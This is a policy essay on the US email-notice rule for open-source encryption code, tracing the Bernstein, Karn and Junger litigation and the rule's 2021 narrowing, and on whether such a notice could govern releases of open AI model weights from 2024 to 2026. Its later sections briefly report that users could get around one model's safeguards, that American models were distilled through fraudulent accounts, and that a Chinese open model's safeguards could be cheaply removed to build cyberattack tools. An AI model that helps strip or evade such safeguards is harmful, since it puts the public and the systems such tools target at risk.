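# The US email-notice rule for open-source encryption code, and whether it could be a model for releasing open AI models

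## How encryption code came under export control, and how the controls were loosened by 2000

United States export law lets anyone publish encryption source code, the human-readable text of a program that scrambles messages, without asking the government first. From January 2000, publishers had to email officials a copy of the code or its web address. Since March 2021, only publishers of "non-standard cryptography" (proprietary or unpublished methods that no recognised standards body has adopted) have had to send that email, so most publishers no longer need to notify the government.

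A government might also want to keep some foreigners from getting AI model weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves. Developers of open-weight models publish these weights for anyone to download, run and modify. Whether a notice like the encryption email could govern such releases depends largely on why the government settled for a notice for encryption. It did so only after years of argument, much of it in court.

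### What counts as an export

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) are the Commerce Department's rules on exporting goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), called the Bureau of Export Administration until 2002, writes and enforces them.

Under the definition in force in the late 1990s, which a federal appeals court set out in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (9th Cir. 1999), a person exported encryption software by making it available for transfer abroad. Posting it on a website counted as export unless the person took adequate precautions against foreign downloads. Since an ordinary website is open to everyone, publishing encryption code on one meant exporting it to every country.

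An item can have one of three legal statuses. It may need a licence, which is permission granted case by case before export. It may qualify for a licence exception, which is a standing permission to export without one if the exporter meets stated conditions. Or it may be "not subject to the EAR", which means it is outside the regulations, like most published software. Published encryption source code needed a licence until January 2000, then came under a licence exception that required the email notice. It is now outside the EAR once the publisher has sent any notice still required.

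### Why encryption was different

In the 1990s, most software was exempt from export controls if it was publicly available. The Ninth Circuit listed this exemption along with others for software that came from fundamental research or teaching, that foreigners could already get elsewhere, or that had little American content. Encryption software did not qualify for any of them.

The government said it controlled encryption software because of what the software does. Section 742.15 of the EAR, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Encryption items*, still bases control on the software's "functional capacity to encrypt information" and not on any informational or theoretical value it may have. The underlying concern was that encryption would hinder US eavesdropping. In a declaration quoted by the Ninth Circuit, a State Department official said that the spread of cryptographic products would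 help foreign intelligence targets keep information from the United States, and mentioned foreign militaries, terrorists and drug smugglers.

The functional rationale now fits poorly with the rule, because in the same section BIS treats published encryption source code as not subject to the EAR, even though a program built from published code encrypts as well as one built from secret code. *Milling the F/LOSS* (Zeitouni 2022), a law-review study of export controls on open-source software, finds the same pattern across the regulations, with officials leaving published products uncontrolled even when they are practically identical to controlled proprietary ones. The functional argument can therefore justify controlling published code, but the government has not treated it as requiring that.

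### From the munitions list to the Commerce Department

Until the end of 1996, the State Department controlled encryption exports under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). The munitions list in those regulations included cryptographic software capable of keeping information secret, alongside tanks, body armour and radar. Exporting anything on the list required a State Department licence.

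Phil Zimmermann, who wrote the encryption program PGP (Pretty Good Privacy), became the target of a criminal investigation for publishing encryption software on the internet. Hoffman (2020), in *The History of Code is Free Speech*, recalls that Zimmermann's company, PGP, Inc., later published the program's complete source code as a printed book. The 1997 book used OCR-B, a typeface that scanners read easily. Hoffman gave a box of copies to an acquaintance, who dropped it off at FedEx, and within days a Swedish website displayed the shipping slip. Commerce Department officials called in the company's lawyer, and two weeks later one of them told him that selling a book was not illegal.

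The outcome was less obvious than it sounds. Printed matter was exempt from the EAR, but the Ninth Circuit noted that the government had reserved the right to restrict printed source code that a reader could easily scan. A book set in OCR-B was as clear a case as anyone could have designed, and on Hoffman's account the government let it go. (Hoffman places the transfer of encryption to the Commerce Department after this episode. President Clinton had in fact ordered it in November 1996.)

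Despite that transfer, the encryption rules Commerce issued on 30 December 1996 kept largely the same licensing policy as the old ones. Government lawyers acknowledged this in *Defs.' Opposition to Pls' Motion for Summary Judgment*, a Department of Justice brief of August 2002. Someone who wanted to post encryption code on a website still needed a licence.

### Karn, Bernstein and Junger

Three people sued over these rules in the 1990s. The main issue in all three cases was free speech under the First Amendment to the US Constitution. Later writers have often overstated what the judges decided.

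In February 1994, Philip Karn asked the State Department whether it controlled the export of *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook by Bruce Schneier with source code printed in its fifth part. The department said it did not. Karn then asked about a diskette holding the same code, and the department classified it as a defence article. In *Karn v. US Dept. of State* (1996), Judge Charles Richey of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia upheld the control on the diskette and expressly declined to consider whether the government could have controlled the book.

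Richey assumed, without deciding, that the First Amendment protected source code. He then applied the test for restrictions aimed at something other than the message. Under that test, a restriction must lie within the government's power, further an important interest, and burden speech no more than that interest requires. Karn argued that the code was already circulating abroad through the internet and the book itself. Richey treated this as a disagreement with the President's foreign-policy judgment, which he believed a court should not review. He found it rational to treat the book and disk differently because Karn conceded that using the printed code took more time and effort. While Karn's appeal was pending, responsibility for the controls moved to the Commerce Department. According to a later government brief in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, the appeals court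 sent the case back in 1997 without reversing or vacating Richey's decision.

Daniel Bernstein, who sued in 1995, had more success. As a doctoral student at Berkeley, he had written Snuffle, an encryption method with less than four printed pages of source code. His point was partly political. The rules controlled encryption but not one-way hash functions (formulas that turn an input into a short fingerprint from which the input is hard to recover), and he used Snuffle to show how to build encryption out of any such function. The State Department told him he needed a licence to export the code, an English version of it, and the academic paper describing the method, but dropped the claim about the paper after he sued.

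Judge Marilyn Hall Patel ruled for him three times. In 1996 she found first that source code was speech, and then that the ITAR licensing requirement for encryption software was an unlawful prior restraint, meaning a rule that forbids speech until the government approves it (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 1997). In August 1997 she reached the same conclusion about the Commerce Department's rules and barred their enforcement, but the order never took practical effect because the courts suspended it during the government's appeal.

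On 6 May 1999 a Ninth Circuit panel affirmed her judgment by two votes to one, on narrower grounds. The majority objected to the licensing procedure. Officials could refuse a licence whenever an export seemed inconsistent with "national security and foreign policy interests", which the majority thought was hardly a limit. Applications had a 90-day deadline, but it no longer applied once officials referred a case to the President, and an applicant who was refused could not go to court. The majority also rejected the argument that source code is unprotected because it is functional. If any "direct functionality" cancelled constitutional protection, it reasoned, speech would lose that protection as soon as computers could respond to spoken commands. But the holding covered only source code as cryptographers use it, and the majority took no position on object code, the machine-executable form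 of a program.

This is the ruling people remember, but it has no legal force. The government asked for a rehearing before a larger group of the court's judges, and the Ninth Circuit agreed on 30 September 1999. Its order, *Bernstein v. United States Department Of Justice* (1999), withdrew the panel's opinion.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to put encryption programs on his course website. Commerce officials told him in 1997 that he could export a printed chapter of his textbook containing such code, but would need a licence to export an electronic copy. He lost in the district court, but the Sixth Circuit reversed that decision in *Junger v. Daley* (2000), holding that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas about programming. The court did not strike down the export rules. It said that national security can outweigh speech, but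 that the government must show that the harms are real and that the regulation will reduce them, and it found that the evidence did not settle the matter. It sent the case back for the lower court to consider in light of Commerce's recent amendments to the rules.

### How the Bernstein case ended

Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, writes that the State Department settled with Bernstein before the larger court could rule. But the filings that Bernstein lists by date in *Bernstein v. United States* include no settlement. After the January 2000 rule appeared, the Ninth Circuit cancelled the rehearing. In March both sides recommended returning the case to Patel, and the court did so in April.

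Bernstein then challenged the new rules, including the email requirement. *Crypto Case on Indefinite Hold* (Bernstein, 2003) reports that the Justice Department's lawyer, Tony Coppolino, told Patel in October 2002 that the government would not enforce several parts of them. Regulators did not want researchers at a conference "sending us an e-mail every time they change something in an algorithm". Patel relied on these assurances and dismissed the case in 2003, adding that Bernstein could return if he faced "a concrete threat of enforcement".

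The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* dates the ruling to 8 July 2003 and gives the ground as standing, meaning that Bernstein had no injury that entitled him to sue. *Bernstein wins, sort of* (Brockmeier, 2003) reports two dismissals, one on 28 July and another in October. Bernstein's website, cr.yp.to, gives the ground as ripeness, meaning that the dispute had come to court too early. Either ground allowed Patel to end the case without deciding whether the rules were constitutional, and Bernstein's announcement confirms that she did not decide that question.

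### Why the government gave way

The usual explanation for the looser rules is the lawsuits. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), the digital-rights group that represented Bernstein, credits its "landmark legal victory" with greatly reducing the burden on publishers, but does not mention that the court withdrew the opinion. A news report carried by the mailing list Information Security News in October 2003 also presents the changes as a response to the three suits. *The Bernstein Cryptography Case Is Dismissed* (2003), a legal blog post, gives a more cynical account, in which the government eased its rules whenever a court looked likely to strike them down, promised not to prosecute people still covered by them, and so avoided a final judgment.

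The timing of the 2000 change supports this. FindLaw's *Controls on Export of Encryption Source Code in Jeopardy* (1999), a commentary from the week after the panel ruling, predicted that the decision would force a rethink of encryption policy if it survived. Eight months later, with the rehearing still to come, Commerce freed the activity that Bernstein was suing over. The form of the new rule also fits, because the panel had objected to official discretion and open-ended delay, and an email that needs no reply involves neither.

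The evidence that the litigation prompted the 1996 transfer to Commerce is weaker. Government lawyers pointed out in their 2002 brief that the President had announced the transfer three weeks before Patel ruled against the ITAR. The litigation could still have influenced the decision, since she had already held in April 1996 that source code was speech. But the transfer kept the same licensing policy, so it was not much of a concession.

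Litigation cannot fully explain the 2000 change either. When the new rule came out, no binding order required the government to change anything. The panel's opinion was no longer in force, Karn had lost, and Junger had lost in the district court and won on appeal only after the rule was issued. The government could also have met the panel's objections while keeping the licence, by adding firm deadlines, clearer criteria and a right to go to court. By EFF's own account, the revision also eased exports of "lots of other encryption software", which a challenge about publishing source code would not have required.

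Industry pressure explains that breadth better. Zeitouni describes technology firms and civil-society groups jointly opposing restrictive encryption bills in the 1990s, and cites both commercial opposition and the free-speech problem as reasons that controls loosened. The National Association of Manufacturers and the company RSA Data Security were also among the backers of friend-of-the-court briefs in the Bernstein case. Open-source software sharpened the conflict because its commercial value comes from being public, so a rule that keeps it off the internet destroys much of that value.

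Karn argued in 1995 that the code was already available abroad, and the PGP book showed how little the controls could protect while printed code was exempt. The government answered that without controls, foreign intelligence targets would have even more products to choose from, and Richey accepted this. The government held that position for years after strong encryption was circulating overseas, so foreign availability alone does not explain the change in January 2000. More likely, it meant the government had less to lose by relaxing the controls. The lawsuits probably explain the timing and the treatment of source code, and commercial pressure probably explains how far the relaxation went beyond source code.

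### What the courts left open

No appeals court ruling still in force decides whether the government may require a licence to publish encryption source code. The Ninth Circuit ruled that it may not, but withdrew the opinion. The Sixth Circuit held that such code is protected speech, but did not decide how to weigh that protection against national security. None of the three cases produced a ruling on whether a notice requirement is constitutional. EFF says there is "a good argument" that such a requirement is unconstitutional, but concedes that publishers of open-source encryption had gone nearly two decades without harassment under the EAR.

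Courts also have not settled what evidence the government needs to support a national-security claim. Richey refused to review the President's judgment at all, whereas the Sixth Circuit wanted proof that the harm was real. The Ninth Circuit panel mentioned a much stricter standard, under which the government may block a publication only if it would directly and immediately imperil national security, but the government had not argued that encryption code met it. The panel also left open whether object code is speech, because it had no evidence about how cryptographers might use object code to express ideas. That open question is one reason lawyers now disagree over whether model weights are speech.

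## How the notice rule worked from 2000, and why most of it was dropped in 2021

The notice requirement took effect on 14 January 2000 as section 740.13(e), a new paragraph in a licence exception called Technology and Software Unrestricted (TSU). The full text is in the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000).

### What a publisher had to send

The exception covered encryption source code that anyone could get without restriction, as long as the publisher had no agreement charging a fee or royalty on commercial products built with the code. Copyright or a patent did not by itself count as such an agreement, so ordinary open-source code qualified. The Bureau wrote that it had open-source development partly in mind. *Encryption Policy* (2000), its set of questions and answers from October 2000, interpreted "publicly available" generously enough to include code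 posted to a newsgroup or handed out at an open session of an international standards body.

Published code that carried a royalty came under a separate licence exception, ENC, which required the same notice. The main extra requirement was to report when foreign companies used the code in products for sale.

The publisher could send the code's internet address or a copy of the code. The publisher sent the notice to the Bureau and copied the "ENC Encryption Request Coordinator" at Fort Meade, Maryland. The coordinator's email address belonged to the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence agency. The publisher did not have to describe the algorithm, give the key length or say who might use the program. The Bureau estimated that a notice would take five minutes.

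The notice was due "by the time of export". Posting code online could count as exporting it, so a publisher could send the email and upload the code in the same minute.

Officials did not review the code first, there was no waiting period, and section 740.13(e) gave officials no opportunity to refuse. The rules for other encryption were stricter. A company that wanted to export unpublished source code had to submit it for review, and even then could not send it to foreign governments under the exception. Companies could ship many other products to non-government customers 30 days after the Bureau received a complete request, unless officials told them otherwise.

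A publisher should not have expected a reply, because the source-code paragraph did not provide for one. In *Encryption Policy*, the Bureau also explained that it might spot-check notifications for certain commercial products and test software but would "not issue an official response".

### Embargoed countries and public websites

The rule prohibited publishers from knowingly exporting the code, or products developed with it, to Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Sudan or Syria. People in all seven countries could reach an ordinary website, so a strict reading would have made online publication impossible. The Bureau avoided this by specifying that posting code where anyone could download it did not establish "knowledge" of a prohibited export. Posting also did not count as a "red flag", a warning sign that obliges an exporter to ask more about a customer.

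Publishers did not have to screen visitors. Companies offering some other encryption software for download had to check whether each visitor's internet address belonged to a foreign government and make each recipient confirm that the software was not for government use.

The ban still applied to direct transfers. A programmer could post code on a website that people in Iran could visit, but needed a licence to email the same file to someone there. This restriction seems to have protected little, since the recipient could download the file anyway.

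### Amendments from 2000 to 2011

The January rule covered only source code, although most people run programs as object code. In October 2000 the Bureau extended the TSU exception to object code compiled from qualifying source code, if the object code was free of charge. The same amendment added the Bureau's email address to the rule (Federal Register, 2000). In June 2002 the agency, by then renamed the Bureau of Industry and Security, extended TSU to royalty-bearing published code. Its *Revisions and Clarifications to Encryption Controls in the Export Administration Regulations* (2002) also made clear that an unpublished program did not qualify merely because it contained published encryption code.

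Updates were a more practical problem. The Bureau had explained in January 2000 that it required a notice only for the initial export, but the regulation did not mention updates, and a new version of a program could look like a new export. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Encryption Export and Reexport Controls Revisions* (2004) amended the regulation to make clear that a notice was not needed for every update, along the lines of the government's assurances in Bernstein's case. It described the change as removing an existing requirement.

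Under a December 2004 amendment, a publisher who had sent an internet address had to send a new notice only if the address changed, not each time the code there did. A publisher who had sent copies of the code had to send new ones whenever the cryptographic functions changed, so sending an address was much easier. The amendment also set the deadline for notice as "at or before the time" the publisher acted to make the software public. By January 2011, that paragraph of the regulations no longer stated a deadline.

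In that month BIS removed published object code from the EAR if its source code met the conditions of the TSU exception. BIS's *Publicly Available Mass Market Encryption Software* (2011) explains that no regulation stopped people from publishing such software, and that anyone could download it once it was published. Removing it from the EAR would therefore have "no effect on export control policy".

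This reasoning applies equally to source code, which anyone can download once it is online. But BIS stated that it was not decontrolling source code, and did not explain why it treated the two differently. It may have wanted to keep the notices. Officials could also learn about compiled programs from the notices about their source code, so BIS could decontrol the object code without losing any information.

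### From a licence exception to outside the EAR

In September 2016, BIS deleted section 740.13(e) and moved the notice requirement for source code to section 742.15(b), where it remains. According to the Federal Register (2016), the requirement stayed the same, but published source code was now "not subject to the EAR" once the publisher had given notice.

Publishers sent the same email as before, but its legal effect was different. Under the licence exception, the ban on knowing exports to embargoed countries had still applied after the publisher sent the notice. Code outside the EAR has no such condition attached. As far as the EAR is concerned, the programmer can now email the published file to Iran. (The Treasury Department runs separate sanctions, which may still apply.)

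The current rules also benefit foreign manufacturers. A product made abroad can fall under the EAR if it contains enough controlled American material, but published source code that meets section 742.15(b) does not count towards that amount.

### What BIS dropped in 2021

On 29 March 2021 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) ended the notice requirement for most published encryption code. It did so in a rule that mainly carried out changes agreed in the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 countries that coordinate their export controls. BIS's *Export Administration Regulations* (2021) treats the encryption notices separately from those changes, so the agency appears to have decided on its own to drop them. BIS said it aimed to reduce the burden on exporters "while still fulfilling U.S. national security and foreign policy objectives".

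BIS kept the notice only for source code that uses non-standard cryptography. It estimated that this would cut notices about publicly available encryption software by 80%.

BIS does not explain in the rule how it reached that figure. It does explain a similar estimate for the reports that companies file when they classify their own encryption products. BIS calculated that 75% of those reports concerned only mass-market products, and that 80% of the products in them used standard cryptography. Multiplying the two gives the 60% reduction it expected in company reports. Officials may have assumed the same 80% share of standard cryptography for published code, but BIS does not say so in the rule. BIS also did not report how many notices it had been receiving, so the number of notices the change would eliminate is unknown.

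Reducing burden is a weak explanation for dropping an email that took five minutes. The choice of which notices to keep suggests another reason, though BIS did not give it. The NSA learns very little about cryptography from the web address of a program that uses a well-known standard cipher, but it might learn more from a program with an unfamiliar one.

### The rule today

The current section 742.15(b), which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) last updated in February 2025, keeps the earlier procedure for the code it still covers. The publisher emails BIS and the NSA coordinator either the code's internet address or a copy of the code. A publisher who sent the address must notify them again if the address changes, but not if the code there is updated. A publisher who sent a copy must send a new one when the cryptographic functions change.

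If a publisher fails to send a required notice, the code stays subject to the EAR and on its control list, and exporting it to any country except Canada requires a licence unless another exception applies. Posting online still counts as exporting, so skipping a five-minute email can, on paper, make an upload an unlicensed export to almost every country. Sending the notice late would presumably take the code outside the EAR from then on, but the rule does not say that this would excuse the earlier posting.

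### Can a published cipher be unpublished?

Under the 2021 rule, the notice requirement covers only publicly available source code for non-standard encryption, and a non-standard method must be proprietary or unpublished. But posting complete source code also reveals the algorithm in it. Read literally, the rule would treat an unusual cipher as "published" once its code was posted, so the same act would both trigger the duty to send a notice and remove it.

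BIS cannot have intended this, since it expected about a fifth of the notices to continue. A test that makes more sense is whether the algorithm was unpublished just before the release. Under that test, a team that first reveals a new cipher in its code must send a notice, but a team that has already described the cipher in a public paper probably need not. "Published" could also mean that a proper specification exists, not just code from which a reader could work out the method. The word "proprietary" complicates the test further, because a company can publish an algorithm and still own it.

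BIS did not address any of this in the 2021 rule. A publisher in doubt has good reason to send the email, because it takes very little effort and not sending it could result in an unlicensed export.

### One library in 2001, 2017 and 2026

Suppose a small American team posts a free, open-source library on its website. The library contains AES, a widely used standard cipher, and a cipher the team designed itself and has never described publicly.

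| | 2001 | 2017 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which cipher triggers the notice? | Either | Either | Only the team's own |
| What does the team send? | The web address or a copy of the code, to the Bureau of Export Administration and the NSA coordinator | The web address or a copy, to BIS and the NSA coordinator | The web address or a copy, to BIS and the NSA coordinator |
| Does it write again about updates at the same address? | Unclear | No | No |
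| What is the code's status afterwards? | Subject to the EAR, under a licence exception | Outside the EAR | Outside the EAR |

In 2001 the team has to send its message by the time it posts the library. The requirement is the same for standard and non-standard ciphers, so a library with only AES would also need a notice. The team may also post a free compiled version.

In 2017 the regulation no longer states a deadline for the email notice, but the team should still send it before or when it posts the code, because the code stays under the EAR until the team sends the notice. If the team later moves the library to another website, it must send the new address.

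By 2026 the team would not have to send a notice for AES alone. It would need to send one for its own cipher only if the cipher still counted as non-standard when posted, which it would on the more sensible reading of the rule. If the team had presented the cipher at a public conference the year before, it could reasonably argue that no notice was due.

### What the notices achieved

The Electronic Frontier Foundation has called the requirement an "empty bureaucratic formalism". The government's record of leaving publishers alone supports that description, at least from the publisher's side, and the rule gave officials no way to delay a release.

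Officials could still have found the notices useful. Searching for code online was harder in 2000 than it is now, and the notices gave the NSA a list of places where Americans were publishing encryption software. Some publishers sent the code itself. Because the NSA breaks codes, it would plausibly have wanted to know about a new cipher early, even if it couldn't stop the release.

But neither BIS nor the NSA appears to have published any account of how it used the notices. There is no public count of them, no known case in which one led to an investigation or a policy change, and no estimate of how many publishers ignored the rule. BIS's remark about spot-checks shows only that it might check some kinds of notification for compliance.

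The Bureau's paperwork estimates suggest that the number of notices was modest. In January 2000 it expected filers to spend a total of 692 hours a year on the category of encryption paperwork that included source-code notices. At five minutes each, that would be enough time for about 8,300 notices, but the category also included company reports that took four hours each, so the Bureau must have expected far fewer. In 2004 it estimated 680 respondents a year for the whole category. These forecasts do not show how many people actually sent notices.

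The notices also became less informative. After 2004 a publisher could send a web address once and then replace everything stored there, including the encryption, without telling anyone. To track the code, officials would have had to keep visiting the site.

BIS kept the notices for non-standard cryptography in 2021, which is the best evidence that officials valued any of the notices. This evidence is weak, because BIS left its other requirements for non-standard cryptography unchanged in the same rule and may have kept the notices only for consistency.

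## How US export policy has treated open model weights, 2024 to December 2026

The government had excluded encryption code from the general exemption for published software and technology, but it has not excluded model weights. Under section 734.7 of the EAR, an item counts as published once the public can get it without restrictions on passing it along, and posting it on an open website is enough. An American developer can therefore post a model for anyone to download without applying for an export licence or sending an email notice.

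The exemption may not cover every model that people call open, because many developers attach licence terms to their weights. A model probably still counts as "published" if its licence only forbids certain uses, but it might not if the licence forbids users from sharing the weights, since the regulation is about onward sharing.

Weights that a developer keeps private are subject to the EAR, and sending them abroad is an export. Whether that export needs a licence depends mainly on the Commerce Control List, which gives each type of controlled item an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). Until January 2025, no ECCN specifically covered model weights.

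### Monitoring and reporting in 2024

In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), another Commerce Department agency, reported on whether the government should restrict open weights. Its policy options chapter, *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models*, compares restricting weights, monitoring them, and accepting or promoting openness. Restriction could mean a ban on publishing some weights, export controls, a staged release, or government review before publication.

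NTIA thought restrictions might make it harder for hostile states and would-be makers of biological weapons to use the most dangerous models. It also thought they would slow safety research and push investment abroad, and would achieve little if other countries kept publishing. It recommended that the government gather evidence about open models and build the capacity to act on it, but not restrict the models yet. This was only advice, so developers had no new duties.

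NTIA suggested getting the information needed for monitoring from developers, auditors and safety tests, but its examples did not include a notice of each release. Some people who commented for the report argued that the First Amendment protects the publication of weights, and one pointed out that companies might borrow the reasoning of the withdrawn Bernstein opinion.

BIS proposed to collect some of this information in September 2024. Companies would have had to tell the agency each quarter if they were training, or planned to train within six months, a model using more than 10^26 computational operations. They would then have had to answer the agency's questions, including about safety testing and how they protected the weights. The proposal relied on the Defense Production Act and an executive order by President Biden, not on export law. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025,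 before BIS finalized the rule.

The proposal would have required developers of both open and closed models to give notice, without needing approval. In that respect it was closer to the encryption notice than any later measure was. But companies would have reported on training, and publishing the weights would not have triggered a report.

### The January 2025 rule on closed weights

In the last days of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put model weights on the control list for the first time. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) created ECCN 4E091 for the weights of models trained with 10^26 or more operations. BIS used the amount of computation as a rough measure of capability and said it would consider better measures as they appeared.

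Exporting these weights to any country required a licence. BIS would presume approval for 18 listed US partners, such as Japan, Germany and Taiwan, and presume denial elsewhere. A licence exception let companies based in the partner countries receive weights if they met security conditions. The control also covered many models trained abroad, if the developer had used advanced chips made with American technology.

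BIS gave two reasons for being this strict. A terrorist group that obtained a model's weights could keep the model's full capabilities permanently, and anyone can copy weights with ordinary computers, so a single leak could be impossible to undo.

None of this applied to open weights, because ECCN 4E091 excluded any model whose weights were "published" under section 734.7, and it didn't require a notice. A developer with closed weights above the threshold could have posted them online for anyone to download without a licence, but would have needed one to send them privately to a single Brazilian company, and BIS would probably have refused it.

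The exclusion extended to two other groups of models:

- **Modified open models.** A user could train published weights further and keep the result private without bringing it under the control. The extra training could use up to 2 × 10^25 operations, or 25% of the computation needed to match the best published model, whichever was higher. The percentage would take over once that computation passed 8 × 10^25 operations. If matching the best open model took 2 × 10^26, for example, the allowance would be 5 × 10^25.
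- **Closed models weaker than the best open one.** BIS reasoned that nobody would bother to steal a closed model when a better one was free to download.

The second of these meant the threshold could rise as open models improved. If matching the best open model came to require 3 × 10^26 operations, closed models trained with less than that would no longer be controlled. Any company, including a Chinese one, could therefore free its competitors' closed weights from licensing by publishing a very strong model, because the test did not depend on who had published it.

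### Why BIS left open weights out

BIS described the exclusion as consistent with its general practice, and also gave reasons specific to AI. It knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and it judged the best open models less powerful than the best closed ones. It also thought open weights did a lot of good by letting small research groups study safety and defend against cyberattacks, small companies build specialised products such as translation tools, and governments examine the models for themselves.

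BIS concluded that "for now" these benefits outweighed the risks, and said it was "not today" imposing controls. It repeated NTIA's commitment to keep monitoring open models and consider what to do if the risks grew. The exemption for open weights therefore reflected BIS's judgment of the models available in January 2025, and BIS had said it might revisit that judgment.

Elsewhere in the same rule, BIS let exporters ship limited quantities of advanced chips to many countries without a licence if they notified the agency. It did not say whether it had considered a similar notice option for open weights.

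No company ever had to comply with ECCN 4E091, because BIS announced on 13 May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, two days before compliance was due to begin. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the new administration said the rule had "stifled American innovation". In mid-2026, BIS still planned to complete the formal repeal by the end of the fiscal year on 30 September, according to a review by the law firm Miller & Chevalier (2026).

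The announcement made little immediate difference to publishers of open weights, who were already exempt. But it left the government without a settled policy on closed weights when officials became alarmed about them a year later.

### A voluntary review, then a sudden order

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which invited developers of "covered frontier models" to let the government examine them before release. According to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026), the review could take up to 30 days and would focus on cyber capabilities and other national-security concerns. The order expressly created no mandatory licensing or pre-clearance, so developers could decline. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) reports that it gave officials no authority to approve or block a launch.

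Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department took a much harder line, telling Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving any foreign national access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Commerce gave the company 90 minutes to comply. Fable 5 was a version of Mythos 5 with added safeguards for public use, and HSF Kramer reports that officials acted after hearing that users could get around those safeguards. Anthropic had shown the government the model before release.

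Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign nationals, so it switched off both models for everyone. Commerce allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to a limited group of vetted users on 26 June, and lifted the controls on 30 June. HSF Kramer describes the episode as the first use of export controls to restrict foreign access to frontier AI models.

Commerce had used an "is informed" letter, which lets BIS impose a licence requirement on one company without first issuing a general rule. Transformer's commentary *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, published the following day, called the result arbitrary licensing imposed after the fact. It also suggested that the administration's long feud with Anthropic mattered more than the model's dangers. That is hard to test, but the criticism of the procedure holds either way, because Anthropic had no published standard by which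 to predict the order.

### Is using a hosted model an export?

Anthropic's foreign users typed prompts and received answers from the company's computers, but Anthropic had not given them any weights. Whether this kind of access counts as an export is now in dispute.

The letter covered both sending the models abroad and releasing them to foreign nationals. Under the EAR, releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States is a "deemed export" to that person's country. Harvard Law Review argues that ordinary use of Fable 5 releases no controlled technology, because the user never sees the weights, the source code or the model's design. BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to technology is not by itself a release, and it has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside the EAR.

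Commerce could answer that users can extract a model's abilities through distillation, which means training a second model on large numbers of the first model's answers. The essay replies that people can also reconstruct source code from object code, with difficulty, yet the EAR does not treat showing object code to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export. The comparison somewhat understates the practical threat. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) reports that federal investigations found major Chinese developers using fraudulent accounts to collect American models' outputs and copy their capabilities. But the legal question is what "release" means, and the seriousness of a harm does not by itself widen that definition.

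The earlier position of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also counts against Commerce. Its January 2025 rule placed no new restrictions on foreigners' use of advanced models through applications and online interfaces. BIS presented this access as a way for people abroad to benefit from the models while the weights stayed secure.

The regulations Commerce cited did not fit the order well either. One covers military-intelligence uses in a limited set of countries, including Russia and China, but the order applied to foreign nationals from every country. Commerce also relied on a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology, and that law may be a better basis for the order.

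Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its authority. Commerce lifted the order a week later, so the case may end as Bernstein's did, without a decision on the main question. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) warns that if BIS can regulate remote access, its powers could extend to many AI services that export controls have never covered.

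With open weights, by contrast, anyone who downloads a model receives the technology itself, which is a "release" in the ordinary sense of the word. The exemption for published items protects the developer. The Harvard Law Review essay suggests that Anthropic might use this exemption too, but the argument looks weak for weights that Anthropic had never published.

### Kimi K3 and the exclusion of open models

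On 17 July 2026, less than three weeks after Commerce lifted the order, the Chinese company Moonshot AI unveiled a powerful model, Kimi K3. High demand led Moonshot to stop taking new subscribers within three days. The company planned to release the full weights by 27 July (Krywko, 2026, *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*). A White House official said Moonshot had built K3 with banned Nvidia chips and by distilling American models, but Nvidia's chief executive disagreed (Stan, 2026, *White House*).

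By 28 July, people in Silicon Valley were debating whether the United States should ban Chinese open models (Feng, 2026, *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans*). US export controls might have denied Moonshot the chips, but they are a poor tool for stopping Americans from using K3, because that would mean restricting what comes into the country. Even the abandoned 2025 rule would not have covered K3's weights once Moonshot had published them.

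Meanwhile, the White House was settling how the voluntary review would work. In early August, three people familiar with the policy told reporters that the review would not apply to open-weight models (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*). *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) describes the exemption as covering open models made by American companies. The exemption hardly mattered for Chinese models, because the review depended on developers' cooperation. A lobbyist quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) said the review "was never going to be the right tool" for K3.

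The evidence for the exclusion comes from these reports, because the White House did not publish the framework. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, was still asking in mid-October which models it covered. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the review is voluntary in name only. After the June order, developers of closed models have good reason to fear what might happen if they refuse. If the reports are right, developers of open models are not invited to take part.

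Some people in government and industry wanted to go further and restrict American open releases. Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* opposes this, arguing that users abroad would switch to Chinese models. It reports that Chinese models accounted for 41% of the past year's downloads on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. The essay acknowledges that downloads are a crude measure of influence, but they do show that users would have alternatives to American models.

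### The House report on Chinese open models

On 20 November 2026 the chairmen of two House committees published the results of a seven-month investigation into American companies' use of Chinese open models. They also examined whether American companies had a good domestic alternative, according to the House Select Committee on China's announcement of the *Joint Investigation Report* (2026). They found that companies were choosing Chinese models because the models were cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the leading American systems.

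Zhipu is a Chinese company already subject to US trade restrictions. In September an American developer reported that Zhipu's newest open model could build complete cyberattack tools on its own. The model was about as good at this as Mythos Preview, an American model judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The House Homeland Security Committee says someone could remove the Zhipu model's safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing.

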